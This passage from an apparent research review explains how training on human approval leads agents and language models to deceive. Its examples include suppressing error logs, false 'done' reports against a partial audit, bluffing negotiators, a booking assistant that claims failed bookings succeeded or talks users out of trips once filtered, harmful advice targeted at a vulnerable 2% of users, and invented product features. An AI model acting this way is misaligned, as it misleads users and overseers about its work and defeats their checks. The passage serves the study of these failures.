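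Suppression stops benefiting the agent when the ambiguous log looks worse to the human than an open failure. This happens when the human's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + *r*), which is 5/6 when *r* = 1. If the human minded hidden failures more, with *r* = 5, the threshold would fall to one half. The agents that Lang and colleagues trained in a small simulation switched behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold.

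Too much suspicion also does harm. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1, while attempting the installation with normal logging averages −2.5. But an evaluator with a suspicion of 0.9 estimates the return from stopping at −4.4, because the log looks like a cover-up. RLHF therefore selects the attempt with normal logging, and the human loses 3.5 points to make it visible in the log that nothing was hidden, which is called overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy. Attempting the installation with errors suppressed always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because its failures leave the same log as stopping and its successes are visible.

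A second example is closer to an assistant that skips part of a task. An agent installs Python and should then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message and looks the same as never trying. Compared with stopping after Python, success is worth 5 points and failure loses 1. A detailed log would prove success but annoy the human, which reduces the value of success by 1 point. If half the attempts succeed, an attempt is worth 2 points on average with normal logging and 1.5 with a detailed log.

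RLHF never favours the quiet attempt. If the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of meaning success, they value it at 4.5 points, and the agent gets those points every time by not trying. The result is both deceptive inflation and overjustification, because the evaluator had slightly underestimated the quiet policy's successes. If the evaluator puts that chance below 30%, RLHF favours the detailed log instead.

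### Building the evaluator's beliefs into training

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues consider a trainer who knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and looks for a reward that would explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs.

This sometimes works. The beliefs form a matrix **B** with a row for each log and a column for each run. Multiplying **B** by the true returns gives the evaluator's estimates. If a change to the returns averages to zero in every row, it leaves every estimate, and therefore every choice, the same. Some of these changes can't come from any assignment of rewards to states. The paper calls the set of remaining changes the ambiguity. Even unlimited feedback can't distinguish between two reward functions whose returns differ by a member of this set.

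In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, so the feedback contains enough information to find the best policy. In the CUDA example the ambiguity is not zero, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the trainer could add 10 points to the reward for success with suppression and subtract 10 from the reward for success without it, and the changed reward would still fit the evaluator's choices perfectly. An agent trained on that reward would suppress errors even though the trainer had modelled the evaluator correctly.

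The paper tests the repair with a simulated evaluator in four settings, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF never finds the best policy, while the repaired version finds it in three settings. The repaired version fails in the CUDA example with a suspicion of 0.5, where the agent still hides errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting also fits rewards that lead to worse policies.

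The paper proves that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned returns. A trainer would still have to find out what each evaluator believes. People rarely hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so the paper suggests modelling what they expect about the features they care about.

Asking evaluators to choose differently may not help either. Lang and colleagues describe a case with three outcomes, in which the best outcome looks identical to a worse one and the third looks different. The action that usually leads to the best outcome occasionally leads to the third. If evaluators prefer the appearance that the first two share, RLHF favours the action that leads to the worse of them, because that action never leads to the third. If they prefer the third outcome's appearance, RLHF favours the action that leads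 to the third. No rule for choosing between the two appearances makes RLHF favour the best action.

### Hiding things for the human's benefit

An assistant can have reason to hide information even when it gains nothing from being believed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which the assistant and the human share the human's true reward. Only the human knows what that reward depends on, so the assistant has to learn it. Each may also see things that the other can't.

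An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human more information. Interference often lowers the reward that the human and the assistant share. Suppose the assistant's attempt to install some software succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 point if the software is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the human should decline and earn nothing. With a log, they can run the experiment only after a success and earn 0.5 points on average. The assistant's best policy is therefore to switch logging on, including for errors.

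The paper finds three situations in which the assistant has a reason to interfere. In the first, the assistant knows something that it can't say. For example, a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software on the machine. If it can only remove entries, the best policy is to remove the incompatible versions and let the human choose from the rest. Each removal hides a fact about what is available, but a human who knows the rule can tell from the shortened list which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send messages freely.

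In the second situation, the assistant needs to learn what the human wants. A human's choice between two similar computers would not show whether they prefer machines with graphics chips. If the assistant makes one computer appear to have such chips, it can learn the preference from the choice and use it in later decisions. The third situation comes from human error. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points. A short summary names the better option without its value, so the human treats it as worth 4. Under the same model of noisy choice with β = 1, the human earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the full manual, because humans who learn from the manual that the better option is worth only 1 point choose the worthless one more often.

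One simulation tests how many products an assistant should hide from a simulated human who chooses one of five. Each product has one quality that only the human can see and another that only the assistant might see. If the assistant has no private information, every product it hides lowers the average payoff. The more it knows, the more products it should hide, up to a point, because hiding a product also discards what the human knew about it. When the human chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five.

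Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form beliefs that are right on average, though less certain. That condition is demanding, and interference, like exaggeration, can mislead people. Someone who takes the shortened CUDA list at face value will wrongly think that the missing versions are unavailable, and the human who sees the altered computer is looking at false information. The clearer difference from exaggeration is that this assistant gets no extra reward when the human overestimates its work. Free communication removes the helpful assistant's need to hide its private knowledge, but it gives an agent whose reward depends on what the human believes another way to exaggerate.

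### Evaluators who learn and agents that fall short

The theorem on deceptive inflation assumes little about the evaluator's beliefs, which can be unreasonable and don't have to be known. Only the repair needs a known belief model. Filan pointed out that if beliefs can be unreasonable, whether a policy counts as deceptive can depend on how badly the human reasons. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator, and someone concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He replied that RLHF would select for opening the refrigerator only if this earned better ratings. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the agent can model anyone's mind, so whether the behaviour should be called deception is a separate question.

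This problem depends on the evaluator's beliefs staying fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues show that if an evaluator knew each policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the average estimate would equal the average true return and the problem would disappear. They consider this unrealistic, but evaluators can learn something from experience. If the CUDA agent always suppresses errors, every log that ends after the driver installation comes from a hidden failure. An evaluator who discovered this would raise their probability of a hidden failure, given such a log, from 0.5 to 1. Their estimate for suppression would fall to its true value of 3.0, and they would prefer normal logging, at 3.5. In ordinary RLHF, however, the reward model continues to reflect the old beliefs until someone collects new comparisons.

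The theorem also describes a policy that is exactly optimal for the estimate after unlimited comparisons, but its proof uses only the fact that one policy has a higher estimate and a lower true return than the other. The proof therefore applies to a model before and after a round of training if the model came to look better while doing worse. Training often improves both the estimate and the true return, and then the proof guarantees nothing. An assistant can still start to exaggerate while getting better at its job, for example if it used to repair four tests and report 0.4, and now repairs six and reports 0.9.

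The proofs also don't show how often trained systems reach such policies, or how large the exaggeration would be. The paper's agents chose among a few actions in a simulated terminal, and a program calculated the best policy for each learned reward. All ten repetitions gave the same result, which supports the algebra but reveals little about language models. A language model learns from a limited number of comparisons and may never try the policy that would score best. Only experiments that train language models on people's approval can show how often the models find that policy.

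## Simulations of small agents that learn to send messages

Simulations can show which policies agents learn by trial and error. An agent with a few possible messages can play the same game millions of times, and researchers can compare its behaviour with theoretical predictions. Much of this work uses a game from economics in which the sender has a reason to exaggerate and faces no penalty for doing so.

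### Advice from a sender who wants a little more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a game in which a sender observes a state *x*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action *y*. The receiver wants the action to match the state, and its payoff is −(*y* − *x*)². The sender wants the action to be higher than the state by a fixed amount *b*, called the bias, and its payoff is −(*y* − *x* − *b*)². Sending a message does not directly lower the sender's payoff, unlike lying in Kartik's model, so economists call the game cheap talk.

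Suppose *b* = 0.1. If the receiver took every message at face value, a sender who saw 0.5 would claim 0.6 and get the action it wanted. Senders at every state up to 0.9 would also add 0.1. A receiver who knew this would subtract 0.1, and the sender would then have to claim 0.7 to get the same action. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

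Vaguer messages can remain credible. Suppose the sender says "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for states above it. The receiver's best actions are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. When the state is 0.3, the sender wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers the lower action when the state is below 0.3 and the higher one when the state is above 0.3, so it never gains by lying.

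The sender can't do better with three messages. For senders on each boundary to be indifferent, every range has to be 4*b* = 0.4 longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest range had zero length, the other two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. So in the most informative equilibrium at *b* = 0.1, "high" covers 70% of all states.

Both sides lose from this. The receiver's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing and always chose 0.5. The sender's average loss is 0.041. If the sender could commit to honesty before seeing the state, the receiver's error would be zero and the sender's loss would fall to 0.01. But once the sender has seen the state, it gains by overstating, and the receiver knows that.

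Every version of the game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. When the bias is 0.25 or higher, this is the only equilibrium.

An assistant rewarded only for being believed is beyond that point. Its reward is greatest when the developer's belief is as high as possible, whatever the true state, which corresponds to a bias of 1 or more. Results for small biases therefore describe a milder case, where the sender gains from being somewhat overrated but loses if the receiver's belief is far from the truth.

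### Two programs that learn together

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, replaced both players with simple learning programs. They reduced the state to six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and gave the sender six messages and the receiver eleven actions. The sender kept a table of estimated payoffs for each message in each state, and the receiver kept a table of estimated payoffs for each action after each message. Neither program had access to the other's table.

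In each round, both programs usually choose the option with the highest estimate but sometimes try another. Each then moves its estimate for that option a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Options with higher payoffs become more common, as they do with a policy gradient, although this is a different method. The programs experiment less over time, and play typically settles in less than a million rounds.

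The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. All of them settled, most on an equilibrium. At the few levels of bias where they did not reach one, a program's average loss from not playing its best response was at most about 0.00085, less than 1% of what the receiver loses when it learns nothing from the messages.

The messages became less informative as the bias grew. On this coarse grid, full honesty is an equilibrium while the bias is below 0.1, because a sender who sees 0.4 and wants an action below 0.5 prefers 0.4 to 0.6. But the programs communicated fully only when the bias was close to zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they had already dropped to the language that is the best equilibrium for biases just above 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the best or second-best equilibrium. Above 0.3, only babbling is an equilibrium. Longer experimentation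 brought the programs closer to the best equilibrium.

The senders learned to be vague without being programmed to. A sender that overstates loses influence because the receiver learns from its own payoffs how much to rely on the messages. When play settles on an equilibrium, the receiver is therefore not systematically misled, as in Kartik's theory.

The exception was a variation in which low states were more common than high ones. The receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring the sender, and the sender earned more. In theory this shouldn't happen, because the receiver could do better by ignoring the sender. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from. If other simulations reproduced the result, it would be important because it would show that a learning sender can exploit a learning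 receiver indefinitely.

Learners that use simple tables are very different from language models. Condorelli and Furlan also cite a 2021 study by Noukhovitch and colleagues, in which agents controlled by neural networks communicated despite a bias. That study placed the states on a circle. Researchers have not worked out the equilibria for that case, so the study can't show how close the networks came to one.

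### A receiver who always knows the current language

In the model of Calvano and colleagues, a similar learning sender faces a receiver who knows the sender's current habits but can't tell its experiments from ordinary messages. The receiver responds to each message by choosing the average of the states in which it is sent. The paper's example is a rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts, who are so numerous that none of them tries to influence how the platform's algorithm learns.

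Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is stable if the bias is larger than half the distance between neighbouring states. The "low" and "high" example helps to explain why. The sender there needs only two messages and sends any others only when experimenting. It experiments equally often in every state, so a spare message carries no information about the state, and the receiver responds by choosing 0.5. That is the ideal choice for a sender in state 0.4, whereas "high" would lead the receiver to choose 0.65. Senders in all states between 0.225 and 0.475 therefore learn to use the spare message, and the two-message language breaks down.

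In simulations with 21 states, the highest states instead share one or more stable messages. Most lower states have their own message, but only temporarily. A sender at a low state learns that the message for a slightly higher state gets it a better action, so it starts to copy that message. The receiver then responds to the message with a lower action, and senders at the higher state move up to another message. The abandoned message at the bottom is now sent only when senders experiment, so the receiver treats it as uninformative. Senders near the middle of the scale then adopt it, and the cycle continues. The paper compares this pattern to an escalator.

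Senders keep inflating their messages, but the receiver is still right on average because it knows what each message currently means. In simulations with biases such as 0.1 and 0.2, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the Crawford and Sobel game. A constantly changing language gave the receiver more information than a stable one that divided the states into a few broad ranges. This result depends on the receiver noticing every change immediately, which few readers of an assistant's reports could do.

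### Exaggeration when both sides want the same thing

Calvano and colleagues then set the bias to zero, so that the sender has no motive to mislead and full honesty gives both sides the highest possible payoff. The sender can still gain by exaggerating, because the receiver has to allow for the sender's experiments.

Suppose an otherwise honest sender replaces 20% of its messages with random ones. A receiver who hears "0.9" knows that the message might be random, and chooses 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. This is too low if the true state is 0.9. If the sender instead claims 1.0, the receiver chooses 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is exactly right. A sender whose state is 0.1 gains in the same way by claiming 0. Senders therefore push their messages towards the ends of the scale. As more states share the extreme messages, the receiver reacts to them more cautiously, which makes it worthwhile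 to exaggerate further.

Random experiments eventually became very rare, but by then the habit of sharing messages at the ends of the scale could have become an equilibrium even without them, and the sender stayed with it. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with a sender that began by babbling and 1,000 with one that began fully honest. With babbling scored as 0 and full honesty as 1, the senders that began by babbling finished between 0.980 and 0.995, and those that began honest finished between 0.985 and 0.997. None finished at 1, including those that started there.

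At a score of 98%, the missing information is concentrated at the ends of the scale. The lowest score equals the minimum that the paper derives for 21 states. A sender gets this score if it uses one message for the four highest states, from 0.85 to 1.0, another for the four lowest, and smaller groups in between. A developer could not tell from such a sender's top message whether a job is finished or only 85% done.

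When the researchers reduced experimentation very slowly, a sender whose interests matched the receiver's nearly always became fully honest, but a sender with different interests ended up worse off. A designer who doesn't know whether the interests match therefore can't choose one schedule that suits both cases.

### Why one language settled and the other cycled

With a bias of 0.2, Condorelli and Furlan's programs would settle, but Calvano and colleagues' sender would not. Neither paper tests this difference directly, but it probably comes from how the receiver treats spare messages.

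Calvano and colleagues' sender never stops experimenting, so its receiver always has a reason to treat a spare message as carrying no information. A sender in some state below the middle then always wants exactly the action that the spare message produces. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver instead learns its response to each message from experience. When they gave the sender nine messages for six states, the receiver learned to respond to the spare ones in ways that did not tempt the sender to use them. Experimentation also dies out in their simulations, so an estimate that is no longer tested does not change.

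How fast the receiver learns also matters. Calvano and colleagues show that their results still hold if the receiver has to learn, provided it learns faster than the sender. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the two learn at the same rate. Neither paper simulates a receiver that learns more slowly, but Calvano and colleagues conjecture that the escalator might then either grow or collapse into babbling.

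This missing case most resembles a developer reading reports from an assistant that its maker is still training. The earlier worked example of a slow partner assumed a single average exaggeration and a scale with no upper limit. A simulation with a slow receiver and a bounded scale would be easy to run and would test the conjecture.

### Bluffing in trades and negotiations

Other researchers have given learning agents tasks closer to ordinary conversation. Efstathiou and Lemon (2014), in *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, trained an agent to trade wheat, sheep and rock with an opponent who followed fixed rules. The agent needed four wheat and five rocks to win. It earned 1,000 points for a win or a draw and lost 100 for a defeat. Nothing it said during the game was rewarded.

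After 5.5 million practice games, the agent won 49.23% of 20,000 test games and lost 45.62%. The researchers then let the agent say "I really need" followed by the name of a resource, and made the opponent gullible. If the agent said it needed rock, the opponent became less willing to hand over rock and more willing to hand over the other two resources. A new agent trained with these moves won 55.58% of its games.

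The agent mainly said that it needed sheep, which was false, and that it needed wheat. It did need wheat, but saying so hid its need for rocks and made the opponent more willing to trade them away. The agent had learned which sentences produced useful trades, and its reward did not depend on whether they were true. A test that counted only false sentences would have missed the misleading claim about wheat.

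The researchers wrote the rule that made the opponent gullible, and the opponent kept trusting the agent throughout millions of practice games. The six extra percentage points therefore measure how well the agent could exploit a weakness that the researchers had built in.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English and, in the final tests, paired them with people. Two negotiators had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved it with Williams's REINFORCE method by having it negotiate with a copy of the imitation model. The agents drifted away from human language when both learned, so the researchers kept the copy fixed and trained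 the model on the human dialogues again after every four reinforcement updates.

They also tried planning, in which the model drafted ten possible replies, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the reply with the best average score. In one conversation, only the hats were worth points to a model with both improvements. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four books that were worth nothing to it. When the person refused, it asked for the hats alone and offered the rest as a concession. It scored 10 points to the person's 6.

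Lewis and colleagues write that they found numerous cases of this feigned interest and that their agents had learned to deceive. They don't give a count for each version of the model, so it's unclear how much the reward contributed. The human negotiators were generally honest, according to the paper, but a few may have bluffed this way and given the model examples to imitate. The planning could also have produced the bluff without any change to the model's learned behavior.

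Maximizing reward seems to have produced another habit. The model with both improvements sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, messages with these words usually came at the end, and few people replied to them with further demands. The researchers suggest that the model therefore predicted that these words would get its offer accepted.

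The scores show how much depends on who is listening:

| Model | Points against the imitation model | Points against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people, counting failed negotiations as zero. People often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to an agent that kept repeating the same demand, whereas the simulated partner rarely walked away. The people believed they were negotiating with another person, so distrust of machines doesn't explain their refusals.

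### Agents that plan around their audience

The agents so far needed no model of what their audience would infer, apart from the simulated conversations that Lewis and colleagues used for planning. In *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind*, Schulz, Alon and colleagues build such a model into their agents from the start. They call this theory of mind, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe and want. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes the game in detail.

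A buyer walks to one of two fruits and eats it while a seller watches. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer has to buy one. Suppose the buyer values an apple at 6 points and an orange at 4, and loses 5 points by walking to either. A simple buyer eats the apple, gains 1 point, and reveals that it probably prefers apples. A buyer that anticipates the seller's inference may eat the orange and lose 1 point instead. This leaves it 2 points worse off at first, but it gains overall if its choice lowers the later price of an apple by more than 2.

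The researchers then add a seller who expects this trick and gives the first choice less weight, and a buyer who plans around that seller. The more sophisticated buyers make choices that reveal less about their preferences, and the suspicious sellers reinterpret those choices or ignore them. Neither side gets a reward for being deceptive or sceptical. But each agent calculates its best move by simulating a less sophisticated version of the other side, rather than discovering its tactics by trial and error.

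A buyer that calculates how to hide its preferences can look the same as a trader that has only learned that saying "I really need sheep" works. If the audience changed, the buyer could work out a new tactic straight away, provided it had an accurate model of the new seller, while the trader would need many more games to learn one.

A robot's movements can also serve as messages. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) assume that people expect a robot to move in the best way for its goal, and that they infer the goal from its movements. A robot that anticipates this can choose its movements partly for what a person will conclude from them. Losey and Sadigh compared robots that planned with conservative, optimistic, rational and trusting models of the human. With the trusting model, the robot's movements became communicative, which influenced people and increased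 their involvement in the task.

This robot had a model of its viewer, unlike the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Losey and Sadigh's user study is valuable because it included real people, but their greater involvement doesn't mean that they held false beliefs.

### An overseer who checks 30% of reports

Few simulations include an agent that reports on finished work, as the coding assistant does. One exception is an unreviewed experiment posted on an internet forum, with a single completed training run. In it, an agent managed two builders and reported which tasks they had completed. An automatic overseer checked 30% of the reports. The agent gained 100 points for a false report that the overseer missed and lost 50 for one that it caught.

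On average, a false report was therefore worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 points. After five million training steps, the agent filed about 59 false reports per episode and completed about 50 tasks, so roughly 54% of its reports were false. The builders succeeded at 90% of their tasks, so honest work was possible, but the agent earned more by adding false reports to its real ones.

The audit threshold derived earlier predicts this, because only 30% of reports were checked and these rewards would require checking two thirds. The experiment illustrates the calculation but adds little independent evidence, because its author chose rewards that favored lying.

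At 100 points for each completed task and 55 for each false report, the agent should have earned about 8,300 points per episode, but the post gives 5,131. The agent may have lost points in ways the post doesn't mention, or the program may have had a bug. The author planned stricter conditions, with checks on 66% of reports and a penalty of 150 points, but posted before those runs had finished.

### Words that already have a meaning

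The basic Crawford and Sobel game offers no way to measure exaggeration, because the messages have no meaning until the players give them one. If a sender uses "1.0" for a state of 0.8 and the receiver understands it that way, nobody is misled. After each simulation, Condorelli and Furlan renumbered the messages so that lower numbers stood for lower states.

A coding assistant starts with a language that its readers already know. "All ten tests pass" has a meaning that neither side can easily change, and a developer who sees it for the first time has no reason to read it as "about eight". Calvano and colleagues tried to capture this by adding either a small penalty for departing from a message's natural meaning or some naive receivers who took every message literally. The general patterns were the same, and the senders came to use messages close to their natural meaning. But the paper doesn't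 measure how wrong the naive receivers were, which matters most to someone reading a work report.

Tables also leave out the spillover from true claims to false ones that can occur in a language model. Each state has its own row, so what the sender learns to say at 0.6 doesn't directly affect what it says at 1.0.

How real readers would respond is even less certain. Condorelli and Furlan write that people who play the game in laboratories, like simple learning programs, tend to convey slightly less than the best equilibrium allows. Yet one of the two experiments they cite, by Cai and Wang (2006), is titled *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, which suggests the opposite. Calvano and colleagues are considering experiments on how people adapt to advice whose meaning keeps shifting. If people trust messages more than the theory predicts, simulations with a perfectly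 informed receiver will underestimate how far a learned exaggeration would mislead them.

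## Experiments that train language models on people's approval

Rewards for being believed might lead a language model to exaggerate much sooner than an agent with six possible messages, because the model can phrase a claim in many more ways and has already been trained on a great deal of confident writing. But its earlier training might instead limit the exaggeration. Researchers can test this by comparing the same model's claims before and after they train it on approval.

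### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison with paid judges. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had been trained to imitate people's arguments, then trained it with proximal policy optimization, a common policy gradient method, against one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

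Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. To encourage care, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. But they had only three minutes per question, and few people can read 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, in that time. All the evidence was on the screen, but the time limit made it only partially observable.

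In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote short programs. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests of their own. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model for this task, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, whatever it did on the rest. They based this substitute on a pilot study in which the judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

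| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three runs. In the first, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The two question-answering rows start from the same untrained model, but its scores differ by two to six points between them. This difference shows roughly how much the choice of questions and judges matters, and the increases in wrong answers accepted are much larger.

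The model in these experiments always had to name an answer and defend it, so it could not exaggerate by claiming more. Instead, training led the judges to believe the same claims more. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often cited irrelevant evidence or ended up supporting the other answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. A partner who expects inflated numbers can subtract something from them, but cannot correct for a more convincing argument that way.

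The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. On one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and the judge spotted the missing case because the code was clearly laid out. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but the judge struggled to follow it, wrote three tests instead, and accepted it when it passed all three.

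As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models on correctness itself, using the right answers and the full set of tests. Accuracy rose, and judges accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imperfect rewards. The models could therefore improve at both tasks, and the choice of reward determined whether they did. This largely answers a possible objection, that a programmer who fixes the obvious bugs and leaves the subtle ones will also have more of their remaining mistakes accepted, without misleading anyone.

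Error rates rose for most of the judges, so a few gullible or lazy ones don't explain the results either. The share was 71% and 76% among readers in the two question-answering runs and 90% among the programmers, who also spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The statistical evidence for the programmers is thin, though, because there were only ten of them (*p* = 0.049).

The coding run is also weaker evidence about approval than the paper's title suggests, because the model was trained on a substitute reward rather than on anyone's approval. That reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But a model trained on two easy tests may have learned only to pass easy tests, and the judges happened to write similar ones. The question-answering runs are closer to ordinary RLHF because their reward models learned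 from people's ratings.

### A booking that never happened

Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human judging. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead, which let them train models in several settings. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. In most of the settings, another copy of that model played the user and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each round of training made approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the updated model then had new conversations for the next round.

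In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The assistant tries, but the booking tool returns an error. The user sees the conversation but not the tool's output, and tends to give a thumbs down when told that something went wrong.

The assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking when the attempt had failed. It also learned to avoid the subject, either by asking for more travel details as if it had never tried to book, or by trying to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The false claim matches the case in the earlier derivation where an agent reports "done" after a failure, nobody checks, and admitting the error earns no reward. The reward would have been different if users had given feedback at the airport, after discovering that they had no booking, but these conversations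 ended after two exchanges.

According to the derivation, false claims might take a long time to spread if the model rarely makes them at first. Here they spread within a few rounds, even though the starting model almost never behaved badly and training explored only by sampling the model's responses. Williams and colleagues suggest that the method is good at detecting small, harmless-looking changes that earn slightly more approval. If so, there may be intermediate steps between an honest "the booking failed" and a false "you're all set", such as mentioning the error vaguely or leaving it out.

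Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the lie. Before each training round, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The assistant stopped claiming false bookings but talked users out of their trips instead. The filter had removed one way to win approval after a booking error without changing what users rewarded. Using the weather to discourage a trip is also harder to detect, because it involves no claim that anyone could check against the tool's log.

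### Two users in a hundred

Few real users would reward an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs. In another setting, Williams and colleagues divided users who described a personal problem into two groups. Most approved of sound advice, while a small minority approved when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

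This happens because the assistant can tell the groups apart. If approval is worth 1 and disapproval −1, and only 2% of users approve when it encourages harmful habits, an assistant that treated everyone alike would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 for doing so, and training would quickly remove the behaviour. But an assistant that recognises the minority can learn a separate response for them, which the other 98% never see. If the minority is smaller, the assistant learns this more slowly, but it still learns it. Descriptions of the simulated users marked some as gullible, which made the task easier, but the result held when Williams and colleagues left out those hints.

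The 2% result concerns harmful advice to vulnerable people, not false reports about work. In the booking setting, every user rewarded the lie because none of them could see the tool's error. The 2% result suggests that a coding assistant could learn to exaggerate its work only to developers who never check it, if their messages reveal that they don't check. This would not be visible in an average over all developers.

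Standard tests also missed much of the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The study's weak point is that Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users. It shows that a model will learn to tell a lie that users reward, but not how many real users would reward one. They argue that this matters less for booking errors, because users can't penalise a failure they don't see. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

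### Claims about a feature that may not exist

The booking had always failed, so the experiment couldn't show how the assistant's claims depended on the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied the truth and kept everything else the same. A buyer has to choose between three products, sees only their prices, and asks about a feature such as 5G. The assistant has a table of the products' features. In each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers changed the table's entry for the cheapest product, so that the feature was present, absent or unknown. They picked the cheapest product because the buyer would be most pleased if it had the feature, and so most disappointed by an honest "no".

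One experiment compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what each answer claimed about the feature.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Claims it is present, before → after | Leaves it open, before → after | Claims it is absent, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
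| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Even before RLHF, the model erred more often in the product's favour. When the feature was absent, it claimed the feature was present 11.8% of the time, and it made the opposite mistake only 3.7% of the time. RLHF strengthened this tendency so much that the model told buyers the product had the feature in about two thirds of the cases where its own table showed that the feature was absent.

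The table also shows that buyers could learn much less from the answers after RLHF. The three conditions were equally common, so a buyer who knew nothing would give the feature a one-in-three chance of being present. A claim that it was present was right 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% of the time afterwards, hardly better than chance. A buyer who understood this could discount the claims and avoid being misled, but could not recover the lost information.

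The model's claims that the feature was absent were right 75% of the time before training and 79% afterwards, but it made them less than half as often after training. *AgentSWE* found a similar imbalance in agents' work reports.

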